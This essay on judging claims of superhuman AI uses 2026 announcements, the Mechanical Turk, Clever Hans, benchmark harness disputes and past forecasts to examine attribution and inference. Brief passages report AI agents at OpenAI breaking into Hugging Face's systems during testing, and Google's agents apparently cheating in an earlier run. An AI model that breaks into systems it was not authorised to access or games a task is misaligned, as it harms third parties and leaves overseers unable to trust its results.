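# Judging claims of superhuman machine intelligence: past episodes and tests

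## What a claim of superhuman intelligence says

Since before there were computers, inventors, companies and commentators have claimed that machines equal or exceed human intelligence. Some claims are about a single task, such as multiplying numbers or playing chess, and others are about thinking in general. The wording is nearly the same for both, and much of the argument over any particular machine comes from people interpreting the words differently.

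On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the maintainers of the proof-checking language Lean soon declared full confidence in it, according to Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026). Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and has a large stake in AI, wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. (The singularity is a hypothetical point past which machines improve faster than people can follow or control.) Musk named no model and gave no evidence in the post, as El Cronista (2026) pointed out.

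Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied some hours later. He wrote that no car yet drives itself everywhere and in all conditions, although companies have billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" in the post, which NDTV (2026) printed in full.

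Musk's evidence was one problem in pure mathematics, and he compared the machine with all the mathematicians who had failed to solve it. LeCun instead compared machines with ordinary teenagers and children, judging them by how much practice each needs to learn a physical skill. A reader can accept both the proof and what LeCun wrote about cars. The two men disagree only about the word "superintelligence", which Musk applied because of a single achievement and LeCun took to cover everything a child can do. Whether driving and housework belong in the comparison is a separate dispute.

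Readers of LeCun's post changed the terms of comparison again. One objected that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training before the first driving lesson. Another wrote that superhuman self-driving cars were already taking paying customers. That may well be right if "superhuman" means safer than the average driver on the roads where these cars operate, but LeCun would still be right about driving on every road in all conditions.

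### Why the machines need testing

Neither man could settle the matter by looking inside Claude. Claude is a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets its abilities from training, in which developers run the program over enormous quantities of text and gradually adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and correct solutions. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes such systems as grown more than designed. Researchers can study individual mechanisms inside a model without being able to explain the behaviour of the whole.

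People find out what a model can do mostly by giving it tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has about 2,500 doctoral-level questions across many subjects. A benchmark score alone shows only how a system did against another system or a perfect mark. To compare the system with people, someone has to give people the same tasks and record how they do, which provides a human baseline. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test whether a system can pick up new skills, people generally score close to 100 per cent, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

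### Six parts of a claim

To check a claim that a machine outdoes people, we need to know what the task was, which people the machine was compared with, under what conditions, how reliably and how broadly it outdoes them, and how much it depended on human help.

A claim of superhuman intelligence should first name a task, because "smart" does not specify one. Blake Richards, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at McGill University, says in Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024) that there is no widely agreed definition of intelligence and no general test for it. In the same article, Michael Littman of the US National Science Foundation says that the best software matches or exceeds people on many objective measures, and that such measures mean more in constrained settings. For example, an afternoon is enough to test whether a machine is better than people at multiplying ten-digit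 numbers.

Most of the disagreement is about which people the machine is compared with. The comparison might be with the average adult, a working professional, the best individual alive, the best team, or humanity together, and these standards are far apart. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s of a machine that surpasses "any man, however clever", which sets the bar at the best individual. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, who researches AI at MIT, set it much higher, at a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people combined.

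Conditions include time, tools and money. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Ben Goertzel, an early researcher on general AI who has used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, says it is faster than he is but does nothing he could not do on his own. By his account, he can match Astra unless there is a deadline. Practice is also a condition, and the one LeCun had in mind with his 20 hours.

Reliability is how often the machine succeeds. OpenAI reported that Astra completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task, according to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. Failing more than a quarter of tasks might be acceptable for drafting but unworkable for payroll. A single success doesn't establish a success rate, which is one difficulty with basing a general claim on the Riemann proof.

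Breadth is the number and variety of tasks over which the advantage holds. Independence is how much of the work the system does without people. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 people at the leading AI companies still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Alpöge, too, credited the proof to himself "working with" Claude.

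Here are three claims taken through all six. The first two are about as secure as such claims get.

| | Pocket calculator | Chess engine | "Smarter than almost everyone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Arithmetic, within the size of the display | Choosing moves in chess | Unstated |
| People compared | Everyone | The best individual players | "Almost everyone", but at what? |
| Conditions | Seconds per sum | Normal match time limits | Unstated |
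| Reliability | Practically every sum | Hardly ever loses a game | Unstated |
| Breadth | A handful of operations | One game | Wide by implication, with no list |
| Independence | A person chooses the sum and keys it in | No help during play; people wrote the program | Unstated |

The empty cells are only part of the trouble with the last column. "Almost everyone" sounds like a high bar and can be a low one, because at any given trade almost everyone is a novice. Suppose one adult in a thousand practises some profession. A machine could then do that work better than 99.9 per cent of adults and still do it worse than every single practitioner. It could repeat this in a thousand professions. Somebody might fairly describe it as smarter than almost everyone, and no employer would have reason to prefer it to a professional on quality alone. (Speed and price could change that, which is why conditions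 need stating.)

Official-sounding definitions leave similar gaps. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system "that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This covers independence and, roughly, breadth, but leaves open which humans the system must outperform and how reliably. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Mocks Elon Musk’s AGI Claim to His Face* presents two definitions Musk has used alongside OpenAI's: "smarter than the smartest human", and able to do anything that a human with a computer can do. A machine could meet the second by matching ordinary office workers and still fall far short of the first.

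### From superhuman to superintelligent

A machine is *superhuman* at a task when it does better than a stated group of people under stated conditions. It is *human-level* when it roughly matches the stated group. The term means little unless the group is named, since amateurs and champions are both human. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which people and which tasks. *Superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, a sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made standard with his 2014 book of that name. The comparison here is with the best humans in each domain.

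Calling a machine superhuman at something means that it beats some group of people on at least one task. Calling it superintelligent means that it beats the best people by a wide margin at nearly every cognitive task. A superintelligent machine would therefore be superhuman at a great many tasks, but being superhuman at one task doesn't make a machine superintelligent. In the 2024 Axios article, Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University illustrated this with the calculator, which is far better than people at arithmetic but much less capable at higher mathematics.

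A calculator does only what its designers built it to do, but a language model that helps with a proof can also write software and summarise a contract. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats the level of intelligence and its generality as separate dimensions. Calculators are superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate but, in his view, already general, because predicting the next word takes considerable knowledge of the world. If he is right, one impressive result from a general system is better evidence about its other abilities than one from a calculator, but it doesn't prove that the system has those abilities and should be weighed with the system's failures.

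The terms also shift in meaning in ordinary use. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. News reports support his complaint. They defined AGI differently when covering a single announcement in September, in which Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The Tribune defined it as AI that can match or surpass human cognitive abilities, TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* as a system that can beat humans at any task involving thought, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* as AI "more capable than humans". These definitions turn Huang's announcement into three claims of different strength, and he had not specified any of them.

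### Other announcements of 2026

Huang's post is easy to check against the six parts because it contains so few of them. He cites the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors behind GPT-6 Astra, its descent from ChatGPT, and 400,000 more processors "coming online next", but he names no task and compares the system with no one. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* observed that this was his second such declaration of the year. His commercial interest and an earlier remark that the term is effectively meaningless made him an easy target for commentators. A seller's interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the product fails.

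Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's Chief Futurist, made a softer claim in August in the podcast *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026). He suggested that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it, because people quietly adapted to abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years earlier. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, had said something similar in May, that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI. He added that they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). Only his remark about these missing abilities describes what a machine can and cannot do, since the AGI remark is about how expectations change.

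Musk had also made such claims before his November post. Axios reported in August that he had been arguing since January that the singularity had begun, and in the summer he wrote, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." The first sentence can be tested one task at a time, and it is true of a fair number of tasks. The second does not follow from it. In November he announced the singularity again, this time claiming "unequivocal" superintelligence rather than superhuman ability at "many things". One theorem, however great, does not justify the stronger claim.

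Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the most fully argued announcement, on the same day as Musk's. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model started solving the hardest problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. Wang argued that these problems already demanded more intellectual ability than most people's daily work. The models still lacked context, specialist knowledge and practical execution, he wrote, but two years of progress on these brought large gains in coding, cybersecurity and independent work. He added that a model has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that AI research is much less demanding than that, so models will probably automate it too. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him at length, including his claim that the remaining gaps "are no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing,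 and experimentation".

Wang was making a forecast, which he qualified with "likely". Past progress gives his argument some support, since AI did move from contest problems to useful software. Its weak point is the assumption that difficulty runs along one scale, so that whoever can solve the hardest problem can also solve all the easier ones. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, deny that there is any "single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They write that AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do.

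The deeper disagreement is about what counts as intelligence. LeCun holds that it shows in how someone handles a new problem without prior training, and he distinguishes it from accumulated knowledge and learned skill. Wang classes know-how as plumbing, but on LeCun's view a system that needs a great deal of experience to acquire that know-how is short on intelligence. Bostrom's description of current models fits LeCun's view. He says that using one is like working with a brilliant and extremely well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Wang could reply that such a recruit will transform most fields anyway, and he might be right, but that would not refute LeCun's definition.

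### Two ways of being wrong

A listener can accept a claim that is false or dismiss one that is true.

The first mistake hurts employers when they cut staff because of what AI can supposedly do and then quietly rehire people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls this pattern the "Klarna Effect". People can also misplace blame. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Riemer and Peter argue that talk of an awakening mind obscured what they regard as a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI. People who hear "emerging superintelligence" may not ask who configured the test.

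The opposite mistake is to refute an inflated claim and miss the narrower, true claim within it. In the same incident, the agents did break in, and they did not need superintelligence to do it. A model can have serious consequences without outperforming people at every task, and Pachocki wrote in September that he was concerned "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. Refutations also go out of date. One reader told LeCun that he sounded like the reader had in 2024, when the reader mocked ChatGPT for miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

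The wording now matters to legislators too. Common Dreams reports that in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligent systems. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Both proposals need a way to tell when a system has reached the threshold. If being "superhuman at many things" is enough, existing machines already qualify, including pocket calculators. A regulator would probably find out too late if a system had to beat all of humanity together at everything, because it would learn that the system had passed the test only afterwards.

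## Who did the work: hidden operators, cues and human help

A regulator who wants to know whether a machine has passed some threshold must first know that the machine did the work. Attribution is the question of how much of a result came from the system and how much from the people or software around it. Alpöge's wording about the Riemann proof, for instance, doesn't make clear how much of the work was his and how much was Claude's. The problem is older than computers, and two early cases show how people got attribution wrong and how a few got it right.

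### The chess player in the cabinet

In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen, an official at the Habsburg court in Vienna, presented the figure later known as the Mechanical Turk. It was life-sized, wore Turkish dress and sat behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top. It moved its own pieces and usually won. After Kempelen's death, the showman Johann Maelzel bought it and toured Europe and the United States with it.

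American Heritage describes how Maelzel, the Turk's exhibitor, let the audience look inside the machine before each game. By candlelight he showed them many levers and gears on the left, a cushion and chessmen in the drawer, and two pieces of brass in the cloth-lined main compartment. Then he turned the Turk round, lifted its robe and opened two more small doors, both with machinery behind them. He shut everything before inviting a volunteer to play at a separate table twelve feet away.

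A strong human player was hidden inside the Turk the whole time. He sat on a sliding seat, and because the exhibitor always opened the doors in the same order, he could move to whichever part the audience was not looking into. The clockwork was shallower than it looked, which left room behind it. Each chessman contained a magnet that attracted a bit of metal hanging under its square, so once the doors were shut, he could tell from below which piece had moved. He kept track of the position on a small board and worked the Turk's arm with levers.

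The audience had seen real machinery in the cabinet, but a person could still have been hidden inside. To rule that out, Maelzel would have had to open every door, front and back, at the same time.

Edgar Allan Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, in 1835, according to the Library of America (2018), and he published an essay on it the following April. Most people already thought it was a fake but wondered how the trick worked, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path*. A Baltimore newspaper had reported that two youths saw Maelzel's assistant, William Schlumberger, climbing out of the machine.

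Poe's most famous argument about the Turk is a bad one. He wrote that the Turk sometimes lost, whereas a "pure machine" would always win. He reasoned that once someone found the principle by which a machine could win one game, extending it to every game would be no harder. That doesn't hold for chess, where a machine can follow a sound method and still choose a losing move because it can't trace every line of play to the end. Chess computers, which are pure machines, lost to strong players for decades.

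Poe also held that there was "no analogy, whatever" between the Turk and Charles Babbage's calculating machine (quoted in Ellison, 2017, *Poe Exposes Maelzel's Automated Chess Player, Part II*). Each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, but a chess player has to choose, so Poe concluded that chess required a mind. Babbage disagreed. The Library of America notes that he thought game-playing machines were inevitable and sketched one for tic-tac-toe late in life. Poe was right that a person operated the Turk, but later machines did play games on their own, as Babbage expected.

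Poe made a much better argument in the same essay. Schlumberger had no visible duties and was nearly always near Maelzel, except during games, when nobody could find him. Once, in Richmond, he fell ill and the exhibitions stopped. The New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player* highlighted this detail in June 1836. The stoppage is good evidence of a hidden player, because an assistant's illness shouldn't affect a machine that plays by itself. Poe still got the method wrong, as he thought the hidden man looked out through gauze in the figure's chest. *E. A. Poe and the Turk* judges most of his deductions correct, except for how the Turk was controlled. Readers who trusted the essay's reasoning because its conclusion was true would also have believed that a machine that loses at chess must have a man in it.

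### The horse that could add

The second case, a horse named Hans, involved no hidden operator and probably no deliberate deception. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent four years teaching Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. By the summer of 1904, he seemed able to add, handle fractions, spell, give the date and name musical notes. He also did this for strangers while von Osten was away.

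In September a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the matter. Different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands, and the group reported finding no tricks and no unintentional signs of any familiar kind. They did not say that Hans could think, although many people thought they had.

In *Clever Hans*, Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that followed in October and November. He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. To test reading, for example, he held up number cards that only the horse could see, then repeated the test when he knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could have known the sum.

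| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The answers were therefore coming from the questioner, and Pfungst next tried to find out how. Hans did just as well when Pfungst stayed silent and did not even whisper the question to himself. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinkers and had the questioner stand beside him, where the horse could hear the questioner but had to struggle to see him. Hans got 89 per cent of 56 trials right when he could see the questioner, 6 per cent of 35 when he certainly could not, and 18 per cent of 11 when nobody could be sure whether he had. He wore the blinkers in all of these trials, so discomfort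 can't explain the difference. Popular accounts often give the 89 and 6 per cent as the results of a different test, of what the questioner knew.

An earlier test could easily have misled people, because von Osten had supplied smaller blinkers and Hans could sometimes see round them. Hans got 24 per cent right in 25 trials when he could not see the questioner, and 72 per cent in 39 trials when nobody could tell whether he could. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen. On that count, Hans answered about half the questions correctly, and a newspaper reader would reasonably have concluded that he didn't need to see the questioner.

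Hans's accuracy also depended on his distance from the questioner. He responded accurately up to three and a half metres away, got a third of the answers right between four and four and a half metres, and got none right beyond that. Von Osten did most of the questioning in this series and thought it was a test of the horse's hearing.

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten and other questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began tapping when he saw this. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst checked the explanation by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent over until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Later, in the laboratory, Pfungst played the part of the horse, tapping with his hand while 25 people who did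 not know the purpose of the test thought of numbers. All but two of them made the same movements without meaning to, though the movements were rarely as large as a millimetre.

Von Osten's movements were too small for most people to see, and he never stood still. The circus manager was looking for the signals that circus trainers use. Strangers made the same movements as von Osten, because people who are waiting for the last tap tense up and then relax. Hans could therefore answer them too, which seemed to prove that nobody was signalling. His admirers explained away every mistake. If Hans insisted that 2 plus 2 was 3, they said he was being stubborn or making a joke.

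Clever Hans won the most followers when he was right and his questioner was wrong. Pfungst could find records of only seven such cases. He attributed several to poor concentration, which made the questioner jerk his head one or two taps late and, by luck, at the correct number. Stumpf writes in the introduction to Pfungst's book that even visitors who knew which movements to look for said there were none.

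The people who accused von Osten of fraud were wrong too. Pfungst thought it very unlikely that von Osten had trained the horse, Hans, to respond to signals. Hans couldn't do arithmetic, but he had an unusual ability to read movements that a professional animal trainer had missed.

### Blinding and removal

These experiments use two methods that work on any performer. One is blinding, or keeping the answer from everyone who might pass it on. The other is removing a suspected helper and checking whether the performance continues, which AI researchers call ablation. Pfungst used the number cards to blind the questioner and the blinkers to stop the horse from seeing him. Schlumberger's illness was an accidental ablation because it removed the suspected operator.

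Blinding shows that the answer is coming from outside, and ablation helps to find how it reaches the horse or machine. But ablation can mislead, because removing something may hurt performance for reasons unrelated to the suspected help. A horse that panics in blinkers might fail at sums it could really do. The trials in which Hans wore blinkers but could still see the questioner are therefore important, because they test whether the blinkers themselves made him fail.

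Someone using a language model can give it the answer without realising it, much as von Osten did with his horse, Clever Hans. Suppose a mathematician asks a model to "check that step again" only when the step is wrong, and stops asking when the proof looks right. The mathematician has told the model where the errors are and when to stop, but the transcript would show only questions. If a person has to pick out the best of twenty answers for publication, that is also a human contribution. To guard against both kinds of help, the experimenter should use a fixed script or a questioner who doesn't know the answer, and should decide beforehand how many attempts count.

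### One model, two scores

The main attribution dispute of 2026 is about the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. A model can't play them without a harness to show it the screen, pass on its moves and control what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

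The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record of play when it gets too long (compaction), so the model can keep using its earlier work. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

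OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, before Astra came out. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. In effect, OpenAI was saying that the official test had lowered the model's score by withholding information it needed.

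I think that complaint is largely fair as a point about ability, but ARC Prize has a good answer. The Standard harness is meant for comparing models, which requires the same conditions for everyone, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter measures how well a model does with the equipment its maker built for it, which is closer to what a customer would get. ARC Prize now reports both scores, with labels.

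Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling with 99.9 per cent, and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from a different one, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains in correcting its own coverage. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent, which is still an enormous improvement due to the model. Astra's score rose by the remaining 37 points when the harness changed.

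The Next Web emphasises that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the Standard harness. This shows how much memory matters in these games, but not that the adapter solved them or contained any knowledge of them. ARC Prize describes the adapter as preserving what Astra has already worked out, unlike von Osten's head movements, which supplied the answer. A harness would contribute knowledge of the games if it contained hints about them, or if its designers had tuned it by watching models fail at those same games.

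*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by Strands Agents, claims that Strands' harness software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. The figure is the vendor's own and needs checking. If it holds up, a near-perfect score with a custom harness doesn't show whether Astra is better than Opus 5, and someone would have to read the Strands code to see whether the extra points came from general memory management or from knowledge of the games.

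To support a claim that a machine beats people, a test has to give the people comparable tools. Using software is no objection if the claim is about what a model and its software can do together, since people use tools too. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own code, and Astra built maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint work of the model and its tools.

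Memory is harder to judge. The human testers could not take notes, but they also did not forget their reasoning after every move, so in that respect the adapter is closer to their situation than the Standard harness is. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96 per cent of levels. It is fair to call this superhuman efficiency at these games, provided the claim mentions the harness.

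### An enzyme and an operating system

Outsiders at least know what the two conditions were with ARC-AGI-3. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reports that a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both statements can be true, because "helped" covers everything from tidying up a conclusion that the group had already reached to seeing something in the data that the group had missed in four years of work.

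A dated record of what the researchers told Claude and what Claude added afterwards would make it much clearer who contributed what. An ablation would also help, in which someone gives the same version of Claude the earlier published literature without the Copenhagen findings and sees how far it gets. If Claude failed that test, it would show that Claude needed the group's work, but not that it contributed nothing, since a human colleague would have needed the data too.

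Google said of its May demonstration that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. A person or an AI had to write those lines, and Google did not say how many attempts that took. The agents also ran inside software that gave them specialised roles and restarted them when they got stuck, and it is unclear whether Google had tailored that software to this task.

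Google said the final run needed no human guidance or correction, but it never defined what would count as either. In an earlier run, the agents appeared to cheat. The team then added safeguards and started again, which was sensible engineering but also a form of human help. Public examples of small operating systems are plentiful because students often write them as coursework, and Google reported no check for copying. It did not release the prompt, the code or the logs.

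Rabanser and colleagues credit Google for publishing the cost, which many developers leave out. They also think the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some kinds of task without getting stuck. That seems right to me. Nobody outside Google can judge how much of this operating system the agents devised themselves, how much came from the prompt, and how much they had seen before.

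### What a developer has to release

For a result like Google's, outsiders need the full prompt, the finished product, the harness code and the complete, dated logs of the run. The logs should mark every point at which a person stepped in, including approvals and restarts. The release should also include failed runs, because one success in fifty attempts is a different result from one success in a single attempt. Over fifty attempts, a person may have learned something from each failure and put it into the next prompt.

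Logs include only the help that someone thought to record, and von Osten would have sincerely recorded that he gave none. The developer should therefore also let someone else repeat the task with parts of the setup removed or replaced. If a weaker model does nearly as well with the same prompt and harness, most of the credit belongs to the people who wrote them. The credit is mostly the model's if the strong model still succeeds with a short prompt and a plain harness. Each test should be run several times, because these systems vary from one run to the next.

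Companies have reasons to withhold some of this material, such as trade secrets and, for hacking demonstrations, public safety. They could still show it in confidence to independent evaluators, whom Rabanser and colleagues want to come from universities, nonprofits and government. Even those evaluators could not tell from the logs what a model had learned during training. To check an operating system written by agents, they would have to compare its code with code that was already public.

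## From a first success to general intelligence: forecasts since 1957

People can agree that a machine did the work and still disagree about what the work implies. They often infer that because a machine has done something that takes intelligence, general intelligence must be near. Wang reasoned roughly like this when he moved from the Riemann hypothesis to the automation of AI research. Scientists and journalists were already drawing this inference in the 1950s, and they often gave dates, so we can check their forecasts.

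### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a learning machine designed by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The New York Times wrote that the Navy expected the eventual computer to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". It also said that later perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech instantly. In the demonstration, an IBM computer simulating the perceptron took about 50 trials to learn to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

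A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a number, its weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. After a wrong answer, it raises or lowers the weights of the inputs that were on. If any set of weights sorts all the examples correctly, this procedure will provably find one after a finite number of corrections. The cards meet this condition, since positive weights for the left side and negative weights for the right sort them correctly.

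For some very simple tasks, though, no such weights exist, so more training can't help. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so *t* can't be below 0. Each input alone should produce a yes, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are 1.

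Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a range of such limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Additional layers of weights overcome the problem above, but nobody then had a good way to train them. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a standard textbook's account that funding for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing". In the 1980s researchers popularised a way to train several layers at once, and today's language models are networks of this kind with many layers.

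Machines now recognise faces and translate speech, so the forecasters of 1958 were right about some of the abilities but badly wrong about how soon machines would have them. Sponsors who lost interest after 1969 made the opposite mistake by assuming that a proof about simple perceptrons applied to neural networks in general. The demonstration with cards could not have shown whether neural networks would gain these abilities.

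### Ten years, then twenty

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic. After this success, Simon declared in a 1957 talk that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years. He and Newell published the talk the following year.

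| Prediction for 1967 | What happened | Did it come true? |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997 | In substance, about 30 years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra, in 1996; Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 | In part, at least 29 years late; people had proposed both statements |
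| A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | In 1997 an audience in Oregon took a piece by David Cope's program for genuine Bach | No agreed date, since an audience is not a panel of critics |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Some cognitive psychologists adopted the approach | No |

Chess was on the list because many early researchers thought that understanding it would lead to everything else. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recall the young scientists' faith that whoever understood great chess would have reached the core of human thought. By the time Deep Blue beat Kasparov, it was clear this was wrong. Deep Blue used special chess hardware to examine around 200 million positions a second, but this did not help it hold a conversation.

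Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation* for it, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

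This defence is only partial, because comparative advantage depends on what each party does relatively best, and people can have one even if machines are better at every job. Simon could therefore expect people to stay employed and still believe that machines would be technically capable of all their work. Machines plainly did not have that capability by 1980, or by 1985 if the later date is used.

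Other forecasters moved the date later. In 1962, I. J. Good guessed that an explosive advance in machine intelligence would come in 1978, 16 years away. In 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away.

Later writers have exaggerated the optimism of the period, however. Life magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and people still repeat the quotation. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found many other reasons to distrust the article, including that it called Alan Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27 per cent expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while the largest group, 42 per cent, thought it would take more than 50.

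### Dreyfus at the chessboard

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at MIT, attacked the inference from a first success to general intelligence in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He found that researchers in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had all got quick, striking results on easy cases, predicted that the rest would follow, and then slowed down or stopped.

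Dreyfus thought progress had slowed because computers of the time worked through explicit facts and rules one after another, whereas people notice what matters without listing everything that doesn't. A good chess player, for example, looks straight at the weak part of the board, and people take the meaning of an ambiguous word from the situation. If general intelligence depends on such abilities, and the programs succeeded only where they could manage without them, then better programs of the same kind would not lead to it. Dreyfus compared this work to alchemy, which had produced real results without getting any nearer to making gold.

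The error Dreyfus described later became known as the *first-step fallacy*, the assumption that an early success is the first part of a continuous path to general intelligence. He compared it to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. The climber does get higher, but the method stops working at the top of the tree.

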